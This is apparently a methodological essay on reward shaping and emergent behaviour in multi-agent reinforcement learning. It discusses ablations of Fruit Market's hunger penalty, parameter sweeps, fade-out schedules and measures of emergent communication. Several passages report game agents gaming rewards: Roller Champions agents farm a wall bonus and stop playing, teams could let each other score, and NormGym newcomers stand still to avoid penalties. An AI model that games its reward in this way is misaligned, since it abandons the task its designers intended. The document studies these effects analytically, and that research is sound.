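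Johanson and colleagues also appear to have trained only one population per condition. They mention no repeats of the hunger experiment, and they say that another 14 experiments in the study were single runs. The 16 agents in a population don't count as 16 repeats, because they learn from interacting with each other. Once a few agents trade, the others can find partners more easily, so the whole population may succeed or fail together.

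The evidence that agents trade with the hunger penalty is stronger than the evidence that they don't trade without it. Trade with the penalty appeared in many populations. In a series that varied the number of trees, apple sales almost vanished only when banana trees were at their scarcest. The evidence that agents don't trade without the penalty comes from one population in the final version of Fruit Market and from the earliest version, from 2018, which had no hunger penalty. The 2018 result gives some independent support, but early versions of Fruit Market had smaller maps, fewer offers and an older learning algorithm. With that algorithm, agents don't learn to trade in the final version even when they have the penalty.

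### Did hunger make trade pay?

Agents trained from scratch without hunger didn't trade, which could be an incentive effect or a discovery effect. The most direct test would have been to switch off hunger in a population that already traded and continue training. Johanson and colleagues instead trained every population from scratch under fixed conditions, and they list changing the conditions during training as future work.

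The parameters of Fruit Market suggest a discovery effect. Any fruit resets the hunger counter, so an agent can avoid the penalty without trading. An Apple Farmer needs about 33 apples for a whole episode. It can harvest these from 17 trees, and it gets a small reward for eating them. The penalty therefore barely reduces the reward of a well-organised agent that doesn't trade, and removing it would do little to make not trading more attractive.

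Without trading, an Apple Farmer could harvest its own bananas. If it walked two tiles between trees, it would spend about 22 steps on each harvest and earn 16 − 0.5 = 15.5, or about 700 per episode. It could earn somewhat more by picking up apples on the way. In the trading population, agents of both types earned about 1,000 per episode, so an agent that gave up trading while the others continued would probably have been worse off, with or without hunger.

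This calculation leaves out discounting and competition for trees, and a better strategy might narrow the gap. An experimenter could check it by training one new agent that cannot make offers among the traders and comparing its return with theirs. If the estimate is right, trade would continue if hunger were switched off after trade had begun, much as the Stag Hunt learners kept cooperating without the planner. The low hunger penalty in the logs would not be enough to show this, because the planner's payments also became small in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

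Restricted No Hunger provides some further support, since its agents traded without any hunger penalty. But they could get the fruit they preferred only by trading, because they could not harvest it themselves. The result shows that agents in that position can learn to trade, and benefit from it, without hunger. This is a weaker test than the ordinary world would have been.

A penalty can also affect the incentive for a social behaviour. In an experiment from *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), agents have to visit goals in the right order and lose 1.5 for visiting them in the wrong one. Agents trained without this penalty had no incentive to learn from the experts that shared their world, because they could find the order by trial and error without being penalised for mistakes. As in Fruit Market, the penalty is for something other than the social behaviour,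 but here it affects whether that behaviour is worthwhile.

Agents in more recent work still have trouble with hunger. *Multi-Agent Craftax* (Al Omari, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) introduced a survival game in which a Forager, a Miner and a Warrior must share what they collect. Only the Forager can gather food and water, and the others die if it doesn't supply them. An agent loses health only many steps after it should have obtained food, so the learning algorithm has difficulty linking the loss to the missed food. Most of the trained agents died of hunger or thirst.

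Al Omari and colleagues then added a reward of 0.1 for each unit of food or water that an agent gained, and a penalty of 0.1 for each unit it lost. Returns rose noticeably in this three-seed experiment. The rewards and penalties cancel, apart from discounting and any supplies left at the end, so the term is close to potential-based shaping and can't have added much to the returns directly. It probably helped by immediately rewarding agents for gaining supplies whose benefit would otherwise have come much later. The hunger penalty in Fruit Market doesn't cancel in this way, so showing that its effect was on discovery requires an argument about the alternatives to trade, and preferably an experiment.

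### What the authors disclosed

Johanson and colleagues were open about the role of the hunger penalty. They call it "reward shaping", state that trade doesn't emerge without it in the standard world, and mention that the 2018 version had already failed without it. They also say that agents should ideally learn to trade without such help. Their section on ablations shows that the penalty matters.

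Their concluding section gives a simpler explanation, which is that agents fail to trade because they eat their apples and then have nothing to offer. Restricted No Hunger showed this explanation to be incomplete, because agents in that condition also ate their apples almost at once and still learned to trade. The section doesn't mention the tendency of Apple Farmers to harvest bananas.

In DeepMind's public summary of the work, which doesn't mention hunger, Johanson and colleagues write that agents can learn economic behaviour "without requiring a programmer to encode domain knowledge". That is accurate for the agents, which were general-purpose learners with no built-in knowledge of markets. But their environment did contain such knowledge, in the form of a hunger penalty that led them to hold fruit they could sell and a mechanism that found them a partner and carried out the exchange.

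The exchange mechanism mattered as much as the penalty. When Johanson and colleagues replaced the offers with actions for dropping fruit or giving it to a neighbour, the agents tried these briefly and then stopped using them. An agent that gives away an apple gets nothing back from a neighbour that hasn't learned to trade. In *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, agents did later learn to swap items by dropping them and picking them up, after the designers added a campfire to the world. So what agents need in order to trade depends on the rest of the environment, and an ablation in one world can't establish it for all others.

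### Separating explanations in other experiments

The same procedure works for any behaviour that disappears when an experimenter removes a reward term and retrains. The removal shows that the term matters, but usually more than one explanation is plausible. The experimenter should write down at least two and work out what each predicts. If the predictions are the same for the conditions already tested, as they were for No Hunger, the next step is to find a condition where they differ.

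A useful addition to Fruit Market would be a rule that agents can't eat a fruit until 20 steps after harvesting it. Agents would have to carry fruit before eating it, but could still choose which fruit to harvest. The table gives predictions for four populations, all without a hunger penalty.

| Change to the world | If the only problem is that agents eat everything | If the only problem is that agents produce the wrong fruit |
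|---|---|---|
| None | No trade | No trade |
| Agents can't harvest the fruit they prefer | No trade | Trade |
| Agents can't eat fruit for 20 steps | Trade | No trade |
| Both changes | Trade | Trade |

Johanson and colleagues ran the first two. The third would more directly test the explanation about eating, because it doesn't change the harvest chances. If trade appeared only with both changes, agents would need both spare fruit and the right kind of fruit. If trade didn't appear even with both changes, something else would be preventing it. Filling in such a table before training helps, because researchers can make almost any result fit an explanation afterwards.

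The experimenter can also log an intermediate step in each explanation. For the habit of eating everything, this is the amount of fruit that agents carry. For producing the wrong fruit, it is the number of apples that Apple Farmers harvest and bananas that Banana Farmers harvest. The experimenter can use these numbers to check whether a change to the world had the intended effect. For example, if agents in the third population carried fruit for 20 steps and then traded, but the Apple Farmers had also switched from bananas to apples, the result would no longer clearly support the explanation about eating.

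The logs should start with the first episode and be frequent enough to show what changed before the behaviour appeared. They should also record each agent separately. An average of half a spare apple per agent could mean that half the agents carry one each, or that one agent in ten carries five and the rest have nothing to trade.

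## Varying the size, timing and combination of terms

Training agents once with a penalty and once without it doesn't show how other sizes of penalty would affect their behaviour. In Fruit Market, players lose reward for each tile they move, and Johanson and colleagues tried three sizes of this penalty. A researcher who had compared only 0 with −0.25 would have concluded that the penalty makes the market behave a little more like a real one, while one who had compared only 0 with −1 would have concluded that it ruins the market.

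### How much of a term

Johanson and colleagues wanted agents to supply more apples when the price rose, as producers do in an economics textbook. For each penalty size, they changed the price by varying the number of apple and banana trees, and recorded how many apples the agents harvested and sold.

| Penalty per tile | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 | Agents trade, but harvest almost the same number of apples whatever the price |
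| −0.25 | Agents trade, and harvest somewhat more when the price is higher |
| −1 | Trade largely disappears, and agents eat the apples they harvest |

Some arithmetic explains the first two rows. An Apple Farmer gets a reward of 16 if it trades the two apples from a tree for two bananas, and 8 if it gets only one banana. With no movement penalty, every tree is worth visiting at either price. With a penalty of 0.25 per tile, the reward offsets the penalty for walking 64 tiles at the higher price and 32 at the lower one, so the price starts to matter, but only for distant trees.

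At −1 these distances shrink to 16 and 8 tiles. Supply should then depend more on the price, but trade with nearby partners should still be worthwhile. The larger penalty is probably more of a problem earlier in training, before agents have discovered trade. An Apple Farmer at that stage gets only 2 for eating two apples, which offsets the penalty for walking 8 tiles at −0.25 but only 2 tiles at −1. It therefore has good reason to stay near its tree, where it seldom meets a Banana Farmer.

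Johanson and colleagues also attribute the lack of trade at a penalty of −1 to how hard it is for agents to discover trade together. Their evidence is another experiment with the same penalty, in which they added a marketplace that always stood in the same spot and made the same offer. Agents consistently learned to trade with it, so the penalty doesn't make all trade unprofitable. The researchers didn't test a value such as −0.5, so it isn't known whether trade fades gradually between −0.25 and −1 or stops abruptly.

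An experimenter can sometimes calculate where a response should change. In the world from *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, three identical-looking goals have a hidden order. An agent gets 1 for the first goal it reaches and 1 for each later goal in the right order, and loses p for a goal in the wrong order. After the first goal, a blind guess between the other two is right half the time and so is worth

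(1 − p)/2

This is zero at p = 1 and −0.25 at the experiment's standard setting of p = 1.5. An agent that hasn't yet learned to use what a wrong guess reveals does best by stopping after one goal. Agents trained alone at this setting learned to do that in every run.

The same penalty gives agents a reason to watch an expert. Watching first avoids a wrong guess half the time, which reduces the average penalty by p/2, or 0.75 at p = 1.5. At p = 0 there is no penalty to avoid, so watching only wastes time. This fits the finding that agents learned from experts at 1.5 but not at 0. It also suggests that the best penalty lies in a middle range, because agents have little reason to watch if it is too small and may give up on the goals if it is too large. A sweep over 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 3 could show such a range, which two sizes can't.

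If there is no break-even point to calculate, multiples of the published value are a reasonable choice, for example 0, ¼, ½, 1, 2 and 4 times. Ratios cover a wider range than equal steps, which is useful when the designer found the value by trial and error. Everything else should stay fixed, including the length of training and the range of seeds. Testing sizes above the published value as well as below it shows whether the behaviour occurs over a wide range or only near the designer's choice.

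### Very small terms

In *Reinforcement Learning Agents for Ubisoft's Roller Champions*, Iskander, Alonso and colleagues (2020) trained agents for a video game in which two teams of three skate around an oval arena with a ball. A team gets a reward of 0.05 for the first checkpoint it passes, more for later checkpoints, and 2 for each point it scores. The developers wanted the agents to skate on the walls, so they added a bonus of at most 0.003 for a ball carrier high on the wall. The agents collected the bonus and stopped playing the game.

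The bonus is tiny compared with the reward for a goal, but agents can collect it continuously. If they received it at every decision, 17 decisions at the top of the wall would be worth as much as the first checkpoint, and 667 would be worth as much as a one-point goal. Each training episode also ended with a goal, so scoring would have stopped agents from collecting more of the bonus. A sweep that started at 0.05 because the other rewards were about that size would have missed the range where the bonus might have been harmless.

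Without the bonus, agents still consistently learned to skate on the walls to escape opponents. An experimenter who compared the two versions by time spent on the wall would have judged the bonus a success. The sweep should therefore record task performance along with the behaviour of interest.

Iskander and colleagues had more success with a multiplier that sets how much one team loses when the other gains. With a multiplier of 1, the game is zero-sum, and the agents played cautiously and never attempted the longer runs that earn several points. With ½, they often attempted these runs and also defended well. With 0, they learned to score multi-point goals very quickly but took longer to learn to defend. All three settings produced competent skaters, so a researcher who tried only one could report caution or daring as a general effect of competition.

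With a multiplier of 0, a team also loses no reward when it concedes a goal, so both teams can earn more by letting each other score. Iskander and colleagues found that self-play, in which agents train against copies of themselves, helped prevent this collaboration.

### Size relative to the task reward

A fixed term can gain or lose its effect when only the task reward changes. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, using agents that reward or penalise each other to maintain cooperation. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent gets R = −1 if both cooperate and P = −2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets T = 0 and the other gets S = −3.

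In one existing method, agents exchange tokens of a fixed value x. Cooperation is then worthwhile only if

x ≥ max{P − S, (T − R)/3}

An agent loses P − S by cooperating with a defector and gains T − R by defecting against a cooperator. With the numbers above, these are 1 and 1/3, so a token worth 1 is just enough to remove the reason to defect. Multiplying all the task rewards by ten leaves the game strategically the same, but a token must then be worth 10. Agents that still exchange tokens worth 1 have a reason to defect.

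Altmann and colleagues tested this with task rewards that started at a thousandth of their normal size and grew steadily during training. Agents with fixed tokens had kept cooperating when the rewards were constant, but cooperation deteriorated when the rewards grew. The same happened with a method in which agents learn how much to reward each other. The remedy, DRIVE, has agents exchange differences between their rewards. In effect, a lone defector and its victim swap rewards, so the defector gets −3 and the victim 0. These differences grow with the task reward, and cooperation lasted.

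The arithmetic applies to any task reward R and fixed shaping term F. For any positive c, agents trained on cR + F have the same preferences as agents trained on R + F/c, because the two rewards differ only in scale. Doubling the task reward is therefore equivalent to halving the shaping. Someone who repeats an experiment but rescales the task reward before adding the shaping terms is testing a different point in the sweep, perhaps without noticing. It helps to state sizes as ratios. In Fruit Market, a movement penalty of −0.25 per tile cancels the reward from a player's favourite fruit after 32 tiles.

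### How to read the curve

If the behaviour changes steadily with the size of the term, the term probably affects a decision that agents make many times per episode, such as whether the next apple tree is worth the walk. The experimenter can then report how much of the behaviour occurs at each size of the term. "Agents trade because of the penalty" would be too crude a summary because it leaves out this relationship.

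An average that changes smoothly can also hide a jump. In Fruit Market, Johanson and colleagues used a map with walls and reduced the number of trees in a neutral region between an apple-rich region and a banana-rich one. They varied a property of the world rather than a reward, but the results can be read the same way. Eight agents started in the neutral region. None became merchants, who buy fruit in one region to resell it in another, when the region had all, three quarters or half of its usual trees. Four did with a quarter of the trees, and six did with a tenth. At a quarter, the four Apple Farmers in the region bought 33 apples each on average, but one bought none and two bought more than 50. On a map without walls, no agent became a merchant even with a tenth of the trees, so the threshold exists only in some worlds.

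A threshold in the size of a reward term may reflect an incentive effect or a discovery effect. The simpler Stag Hunt, with 4 for a shared stag and 3 for a hare, shows how to tell them apart. If the partner hunts the stag with probability p and each attempt earns a bonus b, hunting the stag is better when 4p + b > 3. The bonus that this takes depends on where the hunters start:

| Hunters at the start | Bonus above which the stag is better |
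|---|---|
| Already hunt hares (p = 0) | 3 |
| Choose at random (p = 0.5) | 1 |
| Already hunt stags (p = 1) | −1 |

An experimenter who trains new hunters at each bonus size will find a threshold at 1 and may conclude that stag hunting depends on a bonus of at least that size. But if the experimenter takes hunters that already hunt stags and lowers the bonus step by step, they will keep hunting stags when the bonus reaches 0, and even under a penalty of up to 1. This shows that the bonus had a discovery effect. If the hunters had stopped hunting stags while the bonus was still above 0, it would have had an incentive effect.

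A sweep is therefore worth running in two ways, with new agents at each size of the shaping term and with trained agents while the term shrinks. If the behaviour changes at different sizes in the two sweeps, the outcome depends on the agents' history as well as on the current rewards.

Flat curves are the easiest to misread. The term may not matter, or every size in the sweep may lie on the same side of a threshold. The measure may already be at its maximum, or it may combine two changes that cancel out. Looking at the measure's components usually shows which explanation is right.

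### Fading a term out

Designers often give agents a shaping term early in training and then withdraw it. Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, trained simulated bodies with legs, some of them humanoid, in contests such as sumo wrestling and penalty shoot-outs. Winning earned 1,000 and losing cost 1,000, but an agent that can't stand up will almost never win by accident. At each step the agents therefore received

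αs + (1 − α)R

where s is an exploration reward for things like standing and moving towards the goal, and R is the reward for the result, which arrives only at the end. The factor α fell in a straight line to 0, and agents typically trained on the exploration reward for only 10–15% of the training. They learned to tackle, duck and fool their opponents, and the exploration reward had no terms for many of these skills.

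Bansal and colleagues also trained agents without fading out the exploration reward, and found that this affected the agents' learned behaviour. To see how it could, suppose a wrestler keeps getting, say, 5 per step for standing. With the discount factor of 0.995 that Bansal and colleagues used, standing forever is worth 5/0.005 = 1,000, as much as an immediate win. A wrestler that can stay on its feet for a long time then has much less reason to risk a fall by attacking.

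The fade-out supports the claim that competition sustained the tackling, but not that it sustained everything in the videos, because some bonuses were never faded out. In the penalty shoot-out, a successful defender got an extra 500 if it had touched the ball and another 500 if it was still standing at the end. Bansal and colleagues kept these bonuses because they made the defending look more realistic.

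The formula also changes two things at once, because the reward for winning grows as the exploration reward shrinks. This is fine for training good wrestlers, but to test what the exploration reward does, an experimenter should keep the task reward constant and train on R + αs.

Some schedules have more stages. *Emergent collective intelligence from massive-agent cooperation and competition* (2023) describes agents for Lux, a strategy game in which the side with more city tiles wins. The agents first trained on hand-made rewards for basic skills. They then received a reward only at the end of the game, equal to the square root of the winner's lead, so a lead of one tile was worth 1 and a lead of nine was worth 3. In the final phase, a win was worth 1 and a loss −1, whatever the margin.

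Suppose the finished agents keep building tiles after they are certain to win. The final reward neither encourages nor discourages this, so the habit may be left over from the second phase. Because a behaviour with no drawback can persist after the term that produced it has faded out, persistence is good evidence that the final reward sustains the behaviour only when the behaviour has a drawback, such as using time or food or risking a loss.

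A schedule can also make a term stronger. The experts in *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* had to learn the order of the goals despite a heavy penalty. One, for example, trained with a penalty of 0.5 for about 82,000 episodes and then with a penalty of 1. At 0.5 a blind guess is worth +0.25, so agents keep visiting goals long enough to learn from their mistakes. Agents that faced a large penalty from the start didn't learn an effective strategy, so reproducing these experts requires knowing the schedule as well as the final penalty.

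An experimenter can test whether the timing of a term matters by training four groups for the same length of time: one without the term, one with it only in the first part of training, one with it only in the last part, and one with it throughout.

| Groups that show the behaviour at the end | Likely reading |
|---|---|
| All four | Agents don't need the term |
| Early only, late only and throughout | The term helps agents find the behaviour, at any stage |
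| Early only and throughout | The term helps agents find the behaviour, but only before they settle on something else |
| Late only and throughout | The behaviour depends on the term being present |
| Throughout only | The behaviour needs the term and takes long to learn |

The group that has the term early should then train for a long time without it. The experimenter should also try more than one length of fade-out. The Stag Hunt bonus, for example, had to last until p passed 0.75. If a behaviour disappears after a fast fade but persists after a slow one, the fast fade removed the term too early.

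### Terms in combination

Removing terms one at a time can miss a cause. Suppose that Fruit Market had a small bonus for carrying fruit as well as the hunger penalty, and that either was enough to make agents keep some fruit to sell. Trade would end only if both terms were removed. An experimenter who removed each term separately would still see trade, and might conclude that neither term matters.

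A factorial design avoids this by training agents under every combination of the terms. For two terms A and B, this takes four groups. If Y is the amount of the behaviour, the interaction is

(Y with both − Y with A only) − (Y with B only − Y with neither)

The interaction between two shaping terms, A and B, is the effect of adding B when A is present minus its effect when A is absent. If the interaction is zero, the two effects add up. With k terms there are 2ᵏ combinations, so at five seeds per combination, three terms need 40 runs and five terms need 160. Running the full design is rarely practical for a long list of terms, so it makes sense to start with pairs that could plausibly replace or counteract each other.

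A reward term can also interact with parts of the training setup that are not rewards. At the standard penalty of 1.5, agents that trained alongside experts failed in every run unless they had an extra term in the loss, such as one for predicting what they would see next. The penalty gave them a reason to learn from experts but wasn't enough by itself. In Roller Champions, agents trained with penalties ended up doing nothing until Iskander and colleagues blocked the actions that the game would not allow at that moment, so testing the penalty before and after that change would have given opposite results.

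In *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a newcomer enters a community of six to ten agents with a hidden, arbitrary norm, such as leaving by a particular door. The other agents follow a script, and only the newcomer learns. It gets a reward of 10 for each of two goals, and loses 0.1 per step, 5 for a collision it causes and 20 for breaking the norm. Task success gives half credit for reaching one goal, while joint success requires both goals and no violation.

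Li and colleagues trained newcomers with and without the two penalties. In a third version, they kept the penalties and added a dense reward of 6 for each step towards the goal and −6 for each step away. They used a simple neural network and a convolutional one, which is better suited to maps. The table gives success rates on the layout where the newcomers trained.

| Reward | Simple network: task | Simple network: joint | Convolutional: task | Convolutional: joint |
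|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalties | 100.0 | 6.7 | 98.3 | 8.7 |
| Penalties | 10.7 | 8.0 | 16.0 | 12.7 |
| Penalties and dense reward | 39.0 | 8.7 | 54.7 | 7.3 |

The penalties nearly stopped newcomers from finishing their tasks. Newcomers trained with them waited on about 55% of steps, and in roughly a fifth of episodes they did nothing but wait. This is unsurprising given the rewards. With the discount factor of 0.99, waiting forever brings a total penalty of 0.1/0.01 = 10, while a single violation brings a penalty of 20 and the two goals together are worth at most 20. A newcomer that would break the norm twice on the way to its goals therefore gets a higher return by standing still.

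Joint success barely changed when penalties were added. For the simple network, it rose from 6.7% to 8.0%, a difference of two episodes out of 150. But without penalties, the newcomer finished every time and obeyed the norm in about one episode in 15. With penalties, it seldom finished, but it obeyed the norm in at least three quarters of the episodes it did finish. The penalties therefore had a large effect that joint success doesn't reflect. This doesn't show that the newcomer had learned the norm, because it may have finished mainly in episodes where the norm was easy to obey.

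The dense reward got newcomers moving again but did not make them more compliant, perhaps partly because of its size. Four steps towards the goal earn 24, more than the penalty for a violation, so a newcomer with a long way to go can gain reward overall by breaking the norm. A dense reward of 1 might have led to a different result, so size and combination are hard to study separately.

Li and colleagues didn't train newcomers with the dense reward and no penalties, which is the fourth possible combination. This gap hardly matters for task success on this layout, because newcomers without penalties already succeed 98–100% of the time. The dense reward could add at most two points to that, whereas it added 28 and 39 points when the penalties were present. The missing group could have been informative about joint success. Removing the collision penalty and the norm penalty separately would also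 have helped, because either one might account for the waiting. Each norm had only one training run per version, so the smaller differences in the table mean little.

### A behaviour that survives without the extra terms

Varying the reward can also strengthen a claim of emergence. In *Emergent Coalitions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a bachelor's thesis from Brno University of Technology, Ševčík (2026) trained teams in a game where two knights and two archers hold off waves of zombies. Some zombies carry shields that only knights can break. The baseline rewards each agent for its own kills and the shields it breaks. Six other versions add terms such as a penalty for all survivors when a teammate dies ("Survival"), a bonus for allies near a kill ("Coalition") or a pool of kill rewards for all attacking agents ("Shared Reward"). Ševčík trained each version with five seeds.

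Teams coordinated under the baseline too, mostly with the knights in front and the archers behind. The additions changed how they coordinated. Survival teams kept an almost perfect front line, Coalition teams moved as a tight cluster, and Shared Reward teams spread out, with aggressive knights and distant archers. Ševčík concludes that shaping determines what form coalitions take, not whether they exist.

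The conclusion about form is well supported, with one exception. The Coalition bonus goes to allies within 200 pixels, and the clustering measure counts pairs within the same distance. Clustering under that bonus doesn't count as emergent because it is close to what the bonus directly rewards.

Knights standing in front of archers is weak evidence of coordination, because a sword's short reach would often put them there even if they ignored the archers. Better evidence comes from a test in which Ševčík combined the archers of one version with the knights of another. In 41 of 42 combinations, the mixed team survived for less time than the average of the two original teams, so the members of a team had adapted to each other. The experiment shows that coordination in this game doesn't need any of the six additions, although the baseline still rewards knights for breaking shields and Ševčík notes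 that the game itself favours cooperation.

Ševčík then repeated the training with other settings. In the main setting, agents of the same type share a network and see 400 pixels around them. Each row below differs from the main setting in one way. The numbers are average episode lengths in steps.

| Setting | Baseline | Survival | Shared Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main setting | 556 | 701 | 609 |
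| Agents see the whole map | 502 | 584 | 666 |
| One network for all agents | 379 | 504 | 586 |
| A separate network for each agent | 510 | 510 | 508 |
| Archers can break shields too | 572 | 573 | 668 |

In the main setting, the Survival terms add 145 steps. They add nothing if each agent has its own network, and one step if archers can break shields. The interaction between the Survival terms and the shield rule is therefore about −144 steps, which cancels almost all of the effect. Results vary by several dozen steps between seeds in most settings, so smaller differences in the table may be due to chance, but this interaction is too large to be.

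The form of coordination also depends on the setting. When Coalition agents could see the whole map, they formed a front line rather than a tight cluster, although their bonus for staying close was unchanged. They survived for 539 steps, down from 583. The bonus therefore makes agents cluster in this game when their sight is limited. Ševčík could conclude this only because the experiment varied what agents could see as well as the reward.

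## Measuring the behaviour and deciding how many runs are enough

Reward is a poor measure for comparing agents trained with and without a reward term, because removing the term can change the total even when behaviour stays the same. In Fruit Market, ten players who stand still for a whole episode each lose 970 reward to hunger. Setting the hunger penalty to zero raises their collective reward by 9,700, although none of them has moved. The number of exchanges is zero in both cases, so it correctly measures whether they trade.

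Counting exchanges can mislead too. Johanson and colleagues tried a stricter trading rule, under which the environment swaps fruit only when two offers match exactly. After 100 million steps, agents made about 500 exchanges per episode under this rule and about 200 under the standard one. But they mostly swapped one apple for one banana under the strict rule and three for three under the standard rule, so roughly 500 apples changed hands under the strict rule and 600 under the standard one. The share of their food that agents bought is a better measure of how much they rely on trade. On one map, for example, an Apple Farmer ate about 238 bananas per episode and had bought 227.

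### How shaping affects a language

Emergent language is harder to measure than trade. In a typical experiment, a sender sees something that a receiver needs to know, and sends the receiver symbols that have no meaning at the start. It is easy to recognise when agents swap an apple, but their symbols may mean what the experimenter supposes, something else, or nothing.

One common measure is entropy, which describes how varied the messages are. If the sender uses message m with probability p(m), the entropy in bits is

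H = −Σ p(m) log₂ p(m)

A sender that always sends the same message has an entropy of 0. Four messages used equally often give 2 bits, and 64 give 6 bits.

Boldt, Bisk and Mortensen (2021), who object to added rewards in studies of emergence, reported that shaping in a navigation game biased what the messages meant, changed their entropy, and hid the effects of other variables in the environment. *Modeling Emergent Lexicon Formation with a Self-Reinforcing Stochastic Process* (Boldt and Mortensen, 2022) describes a similar game in enough detail to see how this can happen.

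The receiver starts at a random point in a circle 9 units wide and has 27 steps, each at most 1 unit long, to reach a goal area of radius 1 at the centre. It can't see where it is. The sender can, and sends it one of 64 words before each step. Reaching the goal earns a task reward of 1. The shaping term for each step is

|s| cos θ

where |s| is the length of the step and θ is the angle between the step and the direction of the goal. A full step straight towards the goal therefore earns 1, as much as the whole task.

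This term rewards the receiver for moving in the right direction, so it also rewards the pair for having words for directions. Suppose the sender has k words for equally spaced directions and always picks the one closest to the goal's direction. If the goal is equally likely to lie in any direction, the average shaping reward for a full step is (k/π) sin(π/k).

| Direction words | Entropy if all are equally common | Average shaping per full step |
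|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.58 bits | 0.83 |
| 4 | 2 bits | 0.90 |
| 8 | 3 bits | 0.97 |
| 64 | 6 bits | 1.00 |

Using more words earns more shaping reward in this game, so entropy partly reflects the shaping term. The task reward also favours short routes, because of discounting, but it does not reward the direction of any single step. In one series of runs, the entropy never fell below 2 bits, which requires at least four words, although three directions are enough to get anywhere on a plane. Boldt and Mortensen have no explanation for this. Shaping may be part of the reason, since a fourth word raises the average from 0.83 to 0.90, but a fifth word would raise it further.

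Shaping could also hide the effect of another variable. Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether a larger goal leads to a vaguer language. Under the task reward, vague directions reduce the reward less when the goal is large. With shaping, every imprecise step loses reward however large the goal is, so the languages may come out the same, and the experimenter may conclude that the size of the goal doesn't matter.

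Settings unrelated to reward also change the entropy. Boldt and Mortensen trained agents at 200 learning rates, and entropy fell as the rate rose (rank correlation −0.86). Entropy rose with the amount of experience collected between updates (+0.84, over 600 values). In a follow-up, *Mathematically Modeling the Lexicon Entropy of Emergent Language* (2022), a simple mathematical model predicted the direction of such effects in all 20 combinations of environment and setting. One of the environments gives a reward of 1 whatever the agents do, so messages are useless there and the entropy can only reflect the training process. An experimenter who removes a shaping term and adjusts the learning rate at the same time therefore can't tell which of the two changed the language.

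Higher entropy doesn't necessarily mean a better language. *Entropy Minimization In Emergent Languages* (2019) describes a game in which the sender gets a whole binary number as input and the receiver gets only some of its digits. In successful pairs, message entropy tended towards the minimum the task required. If the receiver has five of eight random binary digits, that minimum is 3 bits, and a sender that used all 8 would send information the receiver already had.

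### Messages that nobody uses

Agents can also appear to communicate when they don't. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, trained pairs of agents on games like the Stag Hunt, but with rewards drawn at random every round. Both agents saw the reward tables, exchanged messages and then acted. Lowe and colleagues measured communication with speaker consistency, the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action. It is zero if the message gives no clue to what the sender will do.

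Speaker consistency was clearly positive, and one agent's messages seemed to indicate its next move. Lowe and colleagues then trained new agents, replacing their messages with random ones before the partner saw them. The partner could learn nothing from the messages it received, yet speaker consistency stayed about the same.

| Speaker consistency | 2 actions each | 4 actions each | 8 actions each |
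|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Partner sees random messages | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| Message output never trained | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

The last two rows show that what looked like a language came from a routine design decision to use one network for both an agent's messages and its actions. To choose an action, the network learns to sort situations by the action they call for, and the message output uses the same sorted information. Even an untrained message output will therefore tend to send different messages before different actions. With separate networks, the pattern almost disappeared.

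Lowe and colleagues distinguish positive signalling, where messages are related to what the sender sees or does, from positive listening, where messages change what the receiver does. Speaker consistency measures only signalling. To measure listening, they changed only the message in a game and calculated how much the receiver's choice of action changed. The choice hardly changed in 89% of the smallest games and 99.9% of the largest. The messages were redundant because an agent could predict its partner's move about as well from the reward tables.

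Comparing messages with the receiver's actions across many games can miss the receiver's reliance on them, so it can't replace this intervention. Suppose one agent always truthfully announces its move and the other always picks the best reply. If the rewards are random in each game, each of the receiver's two actions is the best reply to a given announcement half the time. Averaged over games, the messages and replies are then unrelated, even though the receiver relies on every message.

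Switching off the channel after training is also an unreliable test of communication. Neural networks often fail on inputs unlike those they trained on, so performance may drop even if the messages carried no information. It's safer to replace a message with another that the receiver is used to seeing. Agents that earn more reward when trained with a channel than without one must be using it. If the channel doesn't raise their reward, they may still be communicating, since agents without a channel can sometimes coordinate equally well by convention.

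Researchers use these terms differently. *Emergent Language* (2024), a survey, counts a receiver as listening if it actively processes a message, even if it then disregards it. Lowe and colleagues would require some effect on behaviour. The same pair of agents could pass one test and fail the other, so researchers who report that agents "listen" should state what they changed in the experiment and what happened as a result.

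Showing that the receiver listens doesn't establish what the messages mean. High task success doesn't establish this either, and *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication* (2024) questions whether it is enough to show that communication is meaningful. In *Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language*, Boldt and Mortensen (2025) introduced an algorithm that matches parts of messages with their meanings. In *Communicating in Emergent Language with an Induced Morphological Phrasebook* (2026), they turned such pairings into a phrasebook and built rule-based agents that used it to communicate successfully with the trained ones. This is better evidence than a correlation, because an agent with a wrong phrasebook would send its partner wrong information and the pair would tend to fail.

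### Training on the measure

The biases that Eccles and colleagues added to the loss function favour messages that depend on what the speaker has experienced and listeners whose actions depend on the messages. These biases are closely related to the signalling and listening measures that Lowe and colleagues proposed, so agents trained with them should score well on both. High scores therefore can't show that communication emerged, just as clustering isn't evidence of emergence when agents receive a bonus for staying close. *Language Evolution with Deep Learning* (2024) similarly advises experimenters not to directly reward properties such as compositionality (building messages from reusable parts) if they want to see whether a task produces them.

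Eccles and colleagues designed a game, Treasure Hunt, that provides the separate measure they needed. One agent can find the treasure but can't reach it. The other can reach it but has to search four tunnels unless its partner tells it where to look. Each treasure earns each agent a reward of 1. They first trained 50 pairs with no communication, and the best pair reached a final reward of 13. They then counted any run that scored above 13 as one in which the agents had learned to communicate usefully.

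| Biases | Runs above 13, out of 50 | 95% interval | Average reward of those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 18–42% | 14.67 |
| Listening | 64% | 50–76% | 14.95 |
| Signalling | 84% | 71–92% | 14.69 |
| Both | 94% | 84–98% | 15.41 |

A reward threshold is a reasonable measure here because the biases are in the loss and the reward is the same in every row. The number of control runs also matters. If a new pair is no better than the controls, it has a 1 in 51 chance of beating all 50 of them. With five control runs, the chance would be 1 in 6, and many pairs that don't communicate would count as successes.

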